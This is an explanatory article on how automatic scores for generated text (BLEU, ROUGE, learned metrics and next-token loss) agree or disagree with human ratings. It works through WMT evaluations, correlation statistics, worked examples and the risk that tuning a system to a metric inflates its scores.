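# When training signals for text disagree with human judgment

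## How text is scored and how people rate it

Training adjusts programs that write text, such as translation systems, summarisers and chatbots, to raise or lower a score computed from their output or predictions. This happens so many times that the score has to be quick to compute, and people can't supply it at every step. Instead, people read the finished translation or answer later and judge whether it is good.

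Machine translation researchers have long studied how well automatic scores agree with human judgment, and much of the careful measurement comes from their field. Since 2006, the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) has run a competition in which people rate the output of competing systems. Researchers then use those ratings to check automatic scores.

### Tokens and the four signals

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. A common word such as "house" is usually one token, while "unhelpfulness" may take three or four. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the probabilities add up to 1. After "The cat sat on the", a model might give 0.4 to "mat", 0.1 to "floor" and almost nothing to "parliament". To generate text, the program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to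 the text and repeats the calculation. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the tokens before it.

Training signals for text come in four kinds. Next-token probability is the probability that a model gives to each token that comes next in text people wrote, and training raises it. Overlap metrics, such as BLEU and ROUGE, count the words or word sequences that an output shares with a reference, which is a text a person wrote for the same task. Learned metrics, such as BLEURT and COMET, are neural networks trained on past human ratings to predict the rating of a new text. Reward models also predict human opinion, but developers fit them to people's choices between responses and use them mainly to train chatbots.

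Next-token probability scores text one token at a time. Overlap metrics, learned metrics and reward models each give a finished text a single score, as human raters usually do.

### How people rate a text

The first WMT competitions had people rate each translation twice, for adequacy (how much of the original's meaning survives) and for fluency (how grammatical and natural the result is). WMT later dropped this split. In *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation*, Wei (2019) advises asking a single question about quality, partly because two sets of results are confusing. From 2017, WMT's raters scored each translation on a slider running up to 100, a method called direct assessment. Some raters are harsher than others, so the organisers convert each score to its distance from that rater's own average before averaging across raters.

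Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) replaces the overall score with a tally of errors. In the version that Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) set out in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, a professional translator highlights up to five errors in a passage and labels each with a category, such as mistranslation or grammar, and a severity. A major error adds 5 points, a minor one adds 1, and a minor punctuation slip adds 0.1. A passage too garbled to analyse scores 25. A translation with one major mistranslation and two slightly awkward phrases therefore scores 7, and a perfect one scores 0. The weight of 5 is a convention that Freitag and colleagues chose after trying values from 1 to 10, because it best combined stable rankings with an ability to tell systems apart.

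*Error Span Annotation* (ESA; Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) brings back the overall score. Raters mark each error as major or minor, without assigning a category, and then score the passage from 0 to 100 with the marked errors in view. A German translation of "I've entered the burrata dimension" got 70 because it translated "entered" with a verb that means typing something in. A translation that turned chard into lard in a line about transplanting vegetables got 17.

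Raters can also compare texts instead of scoring each one. WMT had them rank competing translations from 2008 to 2016, and comparison is still the usual method outside translation, as Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) note in *Contrastive ESA*. On the website Chatbot Arena, for instance, members of the public pick the better of two models. Choosing is easy, but a choice doesn't show how large the difference is, and a system compared only with strong rivals will look worse than it is unless a statistical model corrects for this. In the *Contrastive ESA* protocol, raters see several translations side by side and score each from 0 to 100. WMT (2026) evaluated that year's metrics against these contrastive scores.

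A judgment is holistic when one person weighs everything at once and gives the whole text a single verdict, with no fixed rule for how much a clumsy sentence counts relative to a wrong fact. Direct assessment and pairwise choice are holistic. MQM is not, because a formula determines the weights. In ESA, the rater marks errors first but still does the final weighing.

Under the usual formula, a text that is twice as long and has twice as many errors gets twice the penalty, and one wrong verb that causes problems in two places in a sentence may count as two errors. Kocmi and colleagues (2024) compared ESA with an independent expert MQM campaign on 13 English-to-German translators, one of them human. The ESA raters' overall scores put 94.9% of the 78 pairs of translators in the same order as the experts had. Scores calculated by applying an MQM-style formula to the errors the same raters had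 marked agreed less well with the expert ranking, even though the expert scores were also calculated with a formula.

Asking people to mark errors may also affect the scores they give. In the 2025 competition, literary texts got the highest scores, which surprised the organisers. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, suggest that people looking for errors may give high marks to a translation that has none but misses the author's voice. They also note that the literary texts, unlike some others, had not been filtered for difficulty. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) found that both ESA and MQM lean strongly towards accuracy and that different protocols rank the same systems inconsistently, so people's ratings depend to some degree on how they are collected.

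A text's score also depends on who rates it. Zouhar and colleagues had professional translators rate English-to-Japanese translations under standard ESA. Two raters of the same translation differed by an average of 15.9 points out of 100, and raters who scored the same translation twice differed from their own earlier score by 5.9. In a larger campaign that showed one translation at a time, two raters differed by 20 points, while the top five of the ten translators being rated had average scores within 5 points of each other. Only averaging over many texts can separate translators that close.

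### Correlation and pairwise accuracy

To measure how well a metric tracks people, researchers line up two lists of numbers, the human scores x and the metric's scores y for the same n items. Pearson's correlation asks how close the points come to a straight line:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √( Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² )

Here x̄ and ȳ are the averages. The result runs from −1 through 0 (no linear relation) to 1.

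Spearman's correlation is the same calculation on ranks instead of scores, so it ignores the size of the gaps between scores. Without ties it equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of items and d is the difference between an item's two ranks. Kendall's correlation is the number of pairs of items that are in the same order in both lists minus the number that are in opposite orders, all divided by the total number of pairs.

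Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs that a metric orders as people do. In *To Ship or Not to Ship*, Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues (2021) argued for judging metrics this way because people mostly use metrics to decide which of two systems is better. They used 2.3 million human judgments of 4,380 systems.

Suppose five translation systems have these average scores (the numbers are invented):

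| System | Human score | Metric score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 86 | 32 |
| B | 84 | 36 |
| C | 80 | 34 |
| D | 78 | 30 |
| E | 52 | 18 |

Five systems make ten pairs. In each row the gap is the first system's score minus the second's.

| Pair | Human gap | Metric gap | Same order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 2 | −4 | no |
| A, C | 6 | −2 | no |
| A, D | 8 | 2 | yes |
| A, E | 34 | 14 | yes |
| B, C | 4 | 2 | yes |
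| B, D | 6 | 6 | yes |
| B, E | 32 | 18 | yes |
| C, D | 2 | 4 | yes |
| C, E | 28 | 16 | yes |
| D, E | 26 | 12 | yes |

Pairwise accuracy is 8 out of 10, or 80%. Kendall's correlation is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. The metric ranks A third instead of first, and B and C each one place too high, so Spearman's is 1 − 36/120 = 0.7. Pearson's is 0.95.

That last figure is high almost entirely because of system E. Any metric that scores this one terrible system lowest gets four of the ten pairs right, however it ranks the others. Without E, Pearson's correlation drops to 0.42 and pairwise accuracy to 4 out of 6, and the metric still doesn't score the best system highest. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) showed that outliers have this effect in real evaluations too, and often lead to false confidence in a metric.

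Pairwise accuracy also has a weakness, because it penalizes misordering A and B, which people can barely separate, as much as ranking E above A. WMT's recent metric competitions therefore use a soft version that accounts for how statistically certain each difference is.

The spread of quality also affects measured agreement between people. In the 2025 competition, raters who had scored the same set of translations agreed with a Pearson correlation of only 0.23 for English to Chinese, but 0.96 for English to Egyptian Arabic. Many systems had written standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian variety and scored close to zero, which widened the spread of scores. The higher correlation therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the Arabic raters were better.

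### Whole systems and single texts

The items in those two lists can be systems, with scores averaged over many texts, or single texts. Correlations are much higher for systems. Wei reports that BLEU's correlation with human ratings of translation into English was above 0.9 for systems and below 0.5 for segments (the sentences or short passages that translation researchers score one by one). Freitag and colleagues found that the metrics in the 2020 competition had an average Kendall correlation with MQM of 0.64 for English-to-German systems and 0.23 for segments.

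Averaging explains much of the gap, because random errors cancel over a thousand texts. But which metric is better can also depend on the level. In *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) report that the language model GPT-4.1, prompted to rate translations, tied for first place at ranking systems but came far down the list at ranking translations of the same passage. It did worse on that second task than chrF, which only counts shared character sequences. The organisers call the strength of such simple metrics surprising and cannot fully explain it.

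Human disagreement also limits what a score for a single text can mean. *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?* (Proietti, Perrella and Navigli, 2025) took one group's MQM ratings as the truth and scored other groups of raters as if they were metrics. On English-to-German data from 2022, two other MQM groups reached 56% and 61% accuracy on pairs of translations of the same passage. The learned metric MetricX-23 reached 59%, which looks low but is about what a second team of professionals achieves. For whole systems, all three scored between 92% and 95%.

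A metric can exceed this ceiling because, having learned from many raters, it can predict their average better than one more rater can. Proietti and colleagues found that metrics outranked people in several tests, but they warn against calling this human parity. The ranking doesn't show whether a metric came out ahead because it evaluates translations better or because it learned the habits of the particular raters whose ratings served as the reference.

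### Predictor and target

Every figure so far shows how well a metric predicts people's scores for texts that systems have already produced. Training instead uses the metric as a target and changes the texts to raise their scores, so a metric can be good in one role and bad in the other.

The reason is that the metric makes systematic errors. Wei found a Chinese-to-English translation that used the phrase "opening ceremony" three times in one garbled sentence. Human raters put it in the worst third, but it scored 0.48 on BLEU, while a faithful paraphrase of another sentence scored 0.07. As long as few systems write like that, such cases barely lower the metric's correlation with human ratings. A procedure that searches for higher scores can make them common, because it favours whatever raises the score, whether or not a reader would like it.

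This is a case of Goodhart's law. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once policymakers rely on it for control. People now usually state the law more broadly, as the claim that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

In the 2025 WMT competition, the organisers first ranked the entries with a combination of automatic metrics, and Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in all but one language pair. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) had cautioned that such a ranking might favour systems that use metrics to pick among their own candidate outputs. Shy-hunyuan-MT's developers had gone further and trained it to score higher on two metrics closely related to ones in the organisers' combination. Human ratings showed that the metrics had overstated the system's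 quality. For English to Japanese, raters gave it 79.9 out of 100, behind seven others, including Gemini 2.5 Pro at 85.8 and a human translator at 89.2. It was still the best of the small open models in ten language pairs.

Lavie and colleagues then left out the systems whose developers might have tuned them on metrics and measured agreement with human ratings again. The learned metric COMET-22 rose from 0.71 to 0.77 in soft pairwise accuracy, which erased BLEU's lead. BLEU, which simply counts matching words and which few developers now train against, stayed at 0.77.

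However, the largest gain, from 0.57 to 0.68, was for a probe metric that scores the translation without the source, and developers are unlikely to have tuned systems on it. It uses the same underlying language model as COMET-22 and was also trained on WMT ratings, so tuning on one metric may distort the scores of related metrics. Some of the gain may also come from the change in which systems were compared, since those that remained were mostly general-purpose language models and public translation services.

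## Word-overlap scores compared with human ratings

Translation researchers have relied on BLEU since the early 2000s, and summarization researchers have relied on ROUGE. People who build dialogue systems and other text generators later adopted both. *Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG* (Novikova, Dušek and colleagues, 2017) cites a count in which up to 60% of natural language generation research published between 2012 and 2015 relied on automatic metrics.

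### How BLEU and ROUGE work

Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *Bleu*, proposed BLEU as a cheap stand-in for human evaluation of machine translation. It counts n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive words. For each n from 1 to 4, it computes a precision, the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in a reference:

pₙ = (number of matching n-grams in the output) / (number of n-grams in the output)

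Both counts run over every sentence in the test set. Matches for each n-gram are clipped at the most times it occurs in any single reference. Without clipping, the output "the the the the" would have perfect 1-gram precision whenever a reference contained "the".

Precision alone would favour very short outputs, because a system could write only the few words it was sure of. BLEU therefore includes a brevity penalty:

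BP = 1 if c > r
BP = e^(1 − r/c) if c ≤ r

Here c is the total length of the outputs and r is the total length of the references. If a sentence has several references, r uses the one closest in length to the output. The final score is the penalty times the geometric mean of the four precisions:

BLEU = BP · exp( (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + ln p₃ + ln p₄) / 4 )

A BLEU score lies between 0 and 1. Researchers often multiply it by 100, so a gain of "one BLEU point" is a gain of 0.01.

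In *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*, Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn (2006) compare a real machine translation with four reference translations. The sentence is about a man named Orejuela, who looked calm as guards led him to a plane. The machine translation is clumsy and ends "which will to Miami, Florida". With punctuation marks counted as words, 15 of its 18 1-grams occur in at least one reference, as do 10 of its 17 2-grams, 5 of its 16 3-grams and 3 of its 15 4-grams, giving precisions of 0.83, 0.59, 0.31 and 0.20. One reference is also 18 words long, so there is no brevity penalty, and the BLEU score is 0.42.

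ROUGE turns the fraction around. A summary can fail by leaving things out, so ROUGE measures recall, the share of the reference's n-grams that the output contains:

ROUGE-N = (number of matching n-grams) / (number of n-grams in the reference)

ROUGE-1 compares single words and ROUGE-2 compares word pairs. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, even if other words come between them.

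### A good paraphrase and a near-copy

Suppose the reference is "The new drug did not reduce the risk of stroke in older patients", and two systems produce these (invented) outputs:

- Paraphrase: "Older patients who took the new medicine were no less likely to have a stroke"
- Near-copy: "The new drug did reduce the risk of stroke in older patients"

The paraphrase is correct. The near-copy has lost the word "not" and reports the opposite of what happened.

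| | Paraphrase | Near-copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1-gram precision | 5/15 | 12/12 |
| 2-gram precision | 2/14 | 10/11 |
| 3-gram precision | 0/13 | 8/10 |
| 4-gram precision | 0/12 | 6/9 |
| Brevity penalty | 1 | 0.92 |
| BLEU | 0 | 0.77 |
| ROUGE-1 | 5/13 = 0.38 | 12/13 = 0.92 |
| ROUGE-2 | 2/12 = 0.17 | 10/12 = 0.83 |

The paraphrase gets a BLEU score of 0 because it shares no three-word sequence with the reference. BLEU takes the geometric mean of precision scores for different sequence lengths, so one zero makes the result zero. Some versions add a small constant to avoid this. ROUGE-1 penalizes the loss of "not" no more than the loss of "the".

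This test is harsh because BLEU's inventors meant it for large sets of sentences with several references each, and a second reference might well have contained "medicine" or "less likely". But Callison-Burch and colleagues found a similar case in a 2005 evaluation that used four references. One system produced a sentence saying that Iran had "stated that Kharazi's statements to the conference", which is garbled and hides that the minister was boycotting the event. Another system's translation clearly stated that Kharrazi would not attend. The garbled version had more matching 1-grams (27 against 24) and 2-grams (20 against 19), the same number of 3-grams, and slightly fewer 4-grams (10 against 12). Two judges rated how much of the meaning each version kept, giving the garbled one 3 and 2 out of 5 and the clear one 5 and 4. The clear version used "will not attend" where the reference had "would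 boycott", and BLEU cannot match synonyms.

BLEU also accounts for word order only within n-grams. Callison-Burch and colleagues point out that anyone can cut the Miami sentence between neighbouring words that don't appear side by side in any reference, then shuffle the pieces without lowering the score. That gives at least 40,320 versions, most of them nonsense. For some sentences in the 2005 evaluation, the number was above 10⁷³.

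No translator would normally produce those shuffled sentences, so they prove only that BLEU can go badly wrong. Researchers have tried to find out how often it does so on the output of real systems by correlating BLEU scores with human ratings.

### Reiter's review of 284 correlations

*A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU* (Reiter, 2018) treats BLEU, a word-overlap score, as a surrogate endpoint for human evaluation. In medicine, a surrogate endpoint is a quicker measure, such as the amount of virus in the blood of a patient with AIDS, that researchers use because they often can't wait to see whether a drug prolongs life. It is useful only if earlier studies have shown that it predicts the outcome that matters. Reiter checks BLEU with a method borrowed from medicine, the structured review, in which the reviewer finds and selects studies by explicit rules. These rules make it harder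 to pick only the studies that suit an argument.

Reiter searched the titles of papers in the ACL Anthology, a large archive of research on language processing, in June 2017. The search also took in every WMT paper that reported results on metrics. A correlation had to meet several conditions to count:

- The paper was in English and used a standard version of BLEU.
- It reported a Pearson, Spearman or Kendall correlation between BLEU and a human evaluation.
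- It covered at least five systems, or at least five texts if it scored texts one at a time. With fewer than five, a Spearman correlation can't be statistically significant.
- At least one of the writers it evaluated was a program.
- It didn't repeat a result from another paper.

This left 284 correlations from 34 papers. Reiter called a correlation high if it was at least 0.85, medium from 0.70 to 0.85, low from 0 to 0.70, and negative below 0. The thresholds come from a review of surrogate endpoints in cancer research, which took them from the German institute that assesses medical treatments. The institute essentially disregards a surrogate unless reliable studies show a medium or high correlation with patient outcomes.

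BLEU met that standard only for comparing whole translation systems, where most of its correlations with human ratings were medium or high. The correlations were poor for individual translations. They were also poor for programs that generate text from data, both for whole systems and for individual texts. Only six correlations concerned other kinds of system, and five of those were low. Giving each paper equal weight, so that one with dozens of correlations didn't dominate, made little difference.

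Even for translation systems, the figures moved around a great deal. Every WMT competition from 2007 to 2016 compared BLEU with human rankings of systems that translated news between German and English:

| Year | Type of correlation | German to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Spearman | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| 2008 | Spearman | 0.12 | 0.58 |
| 2009 | Spearman | 0.41 | −0.43 |
| 2010 | Spearman | 0.52 | 0.39 |
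| 2011 | Spearman | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| 2012 | Spearman | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| 2013 | Spearman | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 2014 | Pearson | 0.83 | 0.22 |
| 2015 | Pearson | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| 2016 | Pearson | 0.88 | 0.78 |

Only six of these twenty figures reach 0.70, all of them from 2013 or later. The change from Spearman to Pearson in 2014 makes the last three rows hard to compare with the others, but the first seven rows all use Spearman and still range from −0.43 to 0.90. The languages, the type of text and the general method of human evaluation stayed the same. Reiter considers this a serious problem because people use a surrogate to predict results they don't yet have. A researcher with a new group of systems can't tell in advance whether BLEU will rank them as it did in 2013 or in 2009.

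The human evaluations were themselves indirect measures, because they came from paid raters, crowdworkers or the researchers, and none of the 34 papers measured how a system affected its real users. Only one, Belz and Gatt (2008), correlated systems' BLEU scores with how well people performed a task, and all of its correlations were low or negative. The systems in that study wrote short descriptions meant to single out one object, and the researchers measured how quickly and accurately people found it. Reiter and Belz (2009) add in *An Investigation into the Validity of Some Metrics for Automatically Evaluating Natural Language Generation Systems* that the automatic metrics in the study tended to agree with each other, although none correlated significantly with people's performance. Agreement between several overlap metrics is therefore weak evidence that any of them is right.

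### Why the correlations vary

One cause of disagreement between BLEU and human ratings is the mix of systems compared. The 2005 evaluation had seven Arabic-to-English entries. Six were fully automatic and used similar statistical methods to build translations using phrases learned from the same collection of translated texts. For the seventh, English speakers who knew no Arabic chose among automatic translations of each phrase and then edited the result. Human judges ranked this entry first, but BLEU ranked it sixth. Callison-Burch and colleagues report an R² (the square of Pearson's correlation) of 0.87 between BLEU and the ratings for meaning among the six automatic systems, and 0.14 with the seventh included. For fluency, R² dropped from 0.74 to 0.002.

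The researchers then tested whether BLEU also underrated older technology, using Systran, a commercial translator that worked from rules instead of statistics. They trained a statistical system on just 1/64 of the available text, which gave it a BLEU score slightly higher than Systran's. Three judges rated each system's English translations of 300 French sentences, and Systran was far better than its BLEU score implied. A likely reason is that the statistical system had learned its phrasing from the same collection of parliamentary proceedings that supplied the reference translations.

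Rule-based systems may partly explain the correlations in the WMT table. Mathur and colleagues note that strong rule-based systems with low BLEU scores competed in the early years, when the correlations were low. By 2016 teams entered few such systems, and human judges mostly preferred statistical systems. Reiter couldn't test this explanation across all 34 papers, because many don't describe how their systems worked.

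An unusual system can also make a metric look better than it is. In the invented example of five translation systems in the previous section, leaving out the terrible system E cut Pearson's correlation from 0.95 to 0.42. To decide when to leave a system out, Mathur and colleagues needed a rule that an outlier can't distort. Counting standard deviations from the mean doesn't work well, because the outlier drags the mean towards itself and inflates the standard deviation. System E's human score of 52 is only 1.9 standard deviations below the mean of 76. Their rule uses medians, where s stands for the systems' human scores:

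MAD = 1.483 × median( |s − median(s)| )
z = (s − median(s)) / MAD

The outlier test discards any system whose z is above 2.5 or below −2.5. The five human scores were 86, 84, 80, 78 and 52, so the median is 80. The distances from it are 6, 4, 0, 2 and 28, and the median distance is 4. That makes the MAD 5.9 and gives system E a z of −4.7, so it is discarded. The next most extreme system, A, has a z of 1.0 and is kept.

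The rule uses only the human scores. If it also used the metric's scores, it might exclude a system that the metric had scored very inaccurately, which is the kind of error researchers want to find.

Mathur and colleagues applied the rule to the 2019 WMT competition:

| Translation | Systems (outliers removed) | BLEU, all systems | BLEU, without outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 22 (2) | 0.97 | 0.81 |
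| English to Kazakh | 11 (2) | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| Chinese to English | 15 (2) | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Lithuanian to English | 11 (1) | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Gujarati to English | 11 (1) | 0.83 | 0.97 |

For English to German, BLEU had seemed almost as good as YiSi-1, a metric that uses a language model to compare the meanings of phrases. Without the two outliers, YiSi-1's correlation with human ratings fell only from 0.99 to 0.92, while BLEU's fell further, so the bad systems had made the two metrics look more similar than they were. The largest drop was for YiSi-2, which compares a translation with the original instead of a reference. Its correlation fell from 0.92 to −0.01, because it had scored one very bad system low but its scores for the other systems were unrelated to human ratings.

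Removing outliers can also raise the correlation between BLEU and human ratings. In the Gujarati case, BLEU had scored a poor system too highly, and the correlation rose when that system was removed. Readers need both correlations, because reporting only the one without outliers would hide BLEU's mistake.

Correlations can also mislead when they cover only a few systems of similar quality, because chance differences in the human scores can decide the order. In 2019, WMT's organisers noticed that correlations often fell towards zero, or below it, when they looked only at the best four systems, which suggested that metrics fail on good translations. Mathur and colleagues checked this by sliding a window of four systems along the whole ranking, from worst to best. For German to English, BLEU correlated perfectly with the human scores of the systems ranked second to fifth, but the correlation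 for the top four was −1. Swings that large are weak evidence about BLEU. Mathur and colleagues found no consistent trend with quality and concluded that there were too few systems to tell whether metrics get worse as translations get better.

But researchers mostly use BLEU to compare systems of similar quality. Mathur and colleagues therefore checked whether differences in BLEU matched statistically significant differences in human scores for 1,362 pairs of systems from the competition. When the BLEU difference was too small to be significant, people still preferred one of the systems in half of the pairs. When it was significant but below 3 points, human scores did not differ significantly in more than half of the pairs. Even at 3 to 5 points, about a quarter of the pairs were of similar quality. The gains claimed in published papers were usually 1 or 2 points, and gains of that size were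 real improvements only about half the time.

The pattern was the same for neural systems submitted by research teams, so the mix of technologies doesn't explain it. Five metrics, including two based on language models, shared more than half of their errors. Mathur and colleagues treat the human ratings as the truth, so some of these errors may be in the ratings instead.

### Summaries, dialogue and text from data

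A translator has to say what the original says, which limits the number of good translations. Someone writing a summary also chooses what to include, and someone replying in a conversation can say almost anything sensible. A single reference therefore covers a much smaller share of the acceptable summaries or replies than of the acceptable translations.

Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020), in *SummEval*, had three experts rate summaries of 100 news articles by 16 models. The experts gave each summary 1 to 5 for coherence (whether it is well organised), consistency (whether the article supports everything in it), fluency and relevance. Each article had 11 reference summaries, far more than usual. These are the Kendall correlations for whole systems:

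| Measure | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| BLEU | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| chrF | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| Length of copied passages | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.29 |

Kendall correlations tend to be lower than Pearson ones, so Reiter's thresholds don't apply directly. A Kendall correlation is easier to interpret as pairwise accuracy. Without ties, ROUGE-1's correlation of 0.25 for coherence means that it put 62.5% of the pairs of systems in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. ROUGE-L put about 54% in the right order. Overlap metrics match short stretches of text and don't measure how one sentence leads to the next, so a weak result for coherence is unsurprising.

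The higher figures for consistency are less impressive than they look. The length of a summary's copied passages, shown in the last row of the table, predicts consistency better than ROUGE-1 or ROUGE-2, even though it is measured without a reference. A model that copies whole sentences from an article rarely gets a fact wrong. Fabbri and colleagues suggest that the correlation arises because most of the models copied a lot. If so, it could disappear for models that write in their own words, which are more likely to make factual errors.

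The references had problems too. The original ones were bullet points that journalists had written alongside the articles, joined into a paragraph, sometimes with links or teasers for other stories. The experts rated them 3.26 for coherence and 3.77 for relevance, lower than both a baseline that copied the article's first three sentences (4.16 and 4.14) and BART, a neural model (4.18 and 4.25). A system can therefore lose points on ROUGE for writing a better summary than the reference.

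More references don't necessarily help. *SummEval* had ten extra references for each article and still produced the weak figures above. *Neural Text Summarization* (2019), which covered 13 systems and 100 articles, found that the correlation between ROUGE and human ratings weakened as the number of references grew. This surprised the researchers and conflicts with the reasoning behind BLEU, which is that several references should cover different ways of saying the same thing.

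Not all human ratings are a good standard for judging metrics either, so how good a metric appears depends on which group of raters a researcher hires. Fabbri and colleagues also collected ratings of every summary from five crowdworkers, whose average scores had almost no correlation with the experts' averages. When one summary repeated the word "camera" three times in a row, the experts gave it a lower score for fluency, while the crowdworkers gave it similar scores on all four questions.

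For dialogue, the evidence comes from individual replies. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of someone who suggests seeing a film. The reference reply rejects the idea and proposes doing something active. A program's reply accepts and mentions that a film about Turing is out. Both replies are sensible, though they mean opposite things, and BLEU gives the program's reply 0 because it shares no words with the reference.

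The researchers asked 25 volunteers to rate replies from 1 to 5 and kept the ratings of the 23 who agreed reasonably well with the others. Each person saw 20 conversations from Twitter and 20 from a help forum for the Ubuntu operating system, with five replies to each. The best overlap metric on Twitter was BLEU-2, which uses only 1-grams and 2-grams. Its Spearman correlation with the ratings was 0.36 there and 0.04 on Ubuntu. ROUGE's correlations were 0.12 and 0.05. When the researchers split the volunteers into two random halves, the ratings from the two halves correlated at about 0.95, so people largely agreed about which replies were good.

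Part of BLEU-2's correlation on Twitter came from words that carry little meaning. The correlation fell to 0.20 after Liu and colleagues removed punctuation and common words such as "the". Differences in length also affected the metrics more than the human ratings. Replies that differed in length from the reference by more than about six words averaged 0.10 on BLEU-1, against 0.17 for the others, while the human averages were almost equal (2.57 and 2.66).

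Novikova and colleagues studied programs that turn data about restaurants and hotels into sentences, such as "X is a moderately priced restaurant". Crowdworkers rated 2,460 outputs from three systems for informativeness, naturalness and quality. Across all systems and datasets, the highest correlation between a word-based metric and these ratings was 0.30. The researchers also used the metrics to predict which of two outputs for the same data people would rate higher, or whether the two would tie. The predictions were right 30.6% to 49.8% of the time, depending on the dataset and the rating question, compared with 25.4% to 44.5% for random scores.

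The metrics correlated more strongly with human ratings on bad outputs. Among outputs that people considered uninformative, correlations ranged from 0.3 to 0.5, compared with 0.2 at most among average and good ones. But the stronger correlations applied to few outputs, because at most 7% got low ratings. Novikova and colleagues also say that metrics are reliable for comparing whole systems. Their evidence is weak, because each dataset had only two systems, and on two of the three datasets most of the human ratings didn't differ significantly between the systems.

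Reiter and Belz compared overlap metrics with human ratings of weather forecasts for offshore oil rigs. They had 14 people who were used to reading such forecasts rate seven kinds of text, six by programs and one by professional forecasters, separately for clarity and accuracy. BLEU correlated with clarity at 0.58 and with accuracy at −0.28, and none of the five metrics they tested correlated significantly with accuracy. A simple template program came second of seven for accuracy but last on BLEU, because it stated the right facts in words that forecasters didn't use. SumTime, the program that readers rated highest for both qualities, was only fifth on BLEU.

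When Reiter and Belz looked only at texts that reported the same facts, BLEU's correlation with clarity rose to 0.86. They conclude that such metrics can, with caution, help judge wording when the content is fixed, but shouldn't be used to judge content. This result rests on only seven kinds of text, though, and an earlier study of paraphrases found nearly the opposite, that metrics tracked meaning but not fluency. That study used the original sentence as its only reference, so Reiter and Belz suspect that the metrics mostly measured how little a program had changed the sentence, and a sentence with few changes is likely to keep its meaning.

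They also point out that better matching would still compare a text with what a writer wrote, whereas ratings reflect what readers find useful. Writers don't always produce what is best for readers, and in this experiment readers preferred SumTime's forecasts to the ones professionals had written.

### BLEU as a development check

The best argument for BLEU is that the alternatives are slow. Reiter and Belz recall a trial of computer-generated letters to smokers that measured how many people quit, which cost £75,000 and took 20 months. Asking people for their opinions is much cheaper, but an earlier evaluation of SumTime using this method still took two months. A developer who changes a translation system several times a day can't wait for either, and BLEU takes seconds once the reference translations exist.

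Papineni and colleagues had checks during development in mind when they wrote that developers needed to "weed out bad ideas from good ideas". Reiter thinks the evidence supports using BLEU this way for translation, since most of the system-level correlations were medium or high. His review does not support using BLEU as a paper's main evidence that a new method works. A misleading score during development wastes some time, and later tests may catch the error, but in a paper it can send other researchers in the wrong direction or lead them to drop a good idea. Callison-Burch and colleagues suggested that some work on word meanings and grammar that had failed to raise BLEU might deserve another look with human judges.

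"Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research" (2006) recommends BLEU for tracking broad changes to one system over time and for comparing similarly built systems. It also accepts BLEU as a target for tuning a translation system's settings until a better metric is found. It advises against using BLEU to compare very different systems or to detect improvements that affect only a few sentences.

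Mathur and colleagues' results cast some doubt on the first recommendation, because BLEU is least reliable for the small gains that developers usually see. The study compared systems built by different teams. BLEU might be more reliable for comparing two versions of one system, but the study doesn't establish that. Developers have good reason to look for a bug if the score drops ten points after a change to the code, and reason to have people read the translations if it rises by one point.

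Mathur and colleagues wanted researchers to stop using BLEU for translation and switch to chrF, YiSi-1 or a trained metric called ESIM, all of which made fewer errors. But BLEU has stayed in use, and it ranked whole systems surprisingly well in WMT's 2025 competition. That gives developers some reason to keep an overlap metric alongside newer ones, especially if nobody has tuned the systems to raise it. Such a metric is still a poor guide to whether a single translation is good, and the studies give little reason to rely on one for dialogue or text generated from data.

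## Next-token prediction and the quality of whole texts

Next-token training is the first and longest stage in building a large language model. Unlike BLEU and ROUGE, which score finished output, it needs only text that people wrote. Models learn grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning by predicting enormous amounts of this text, but the training doesn't measure whether they can write a good page.

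### Cross-entropy and perplexity

Training lowers a quantity called the cross-entropy loss. For a text of T tokens, y₁ to y_T, it is

L = −(1/T) · Σ ln P(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where P is the probability that the model gave to the token the person actually wrote, given the tokens before it. (A translation model also gets the source sentence.) A token with a probability of 1 costs nothing, one with 0.4 costs 0.9, and one with 0.01 costs 4.6.

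Perplexity is the exponential of this loss. Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a short text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. The probability of the whole text is their product, 0.01. The loss is -ln(0.01)/4, or 1.15, and the perplexity is e^1.15, or 3.2. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among about three equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better, and the minimum is 1. Because perplexity is an average per token, it is only comparable between models that split text into tokens the same way.

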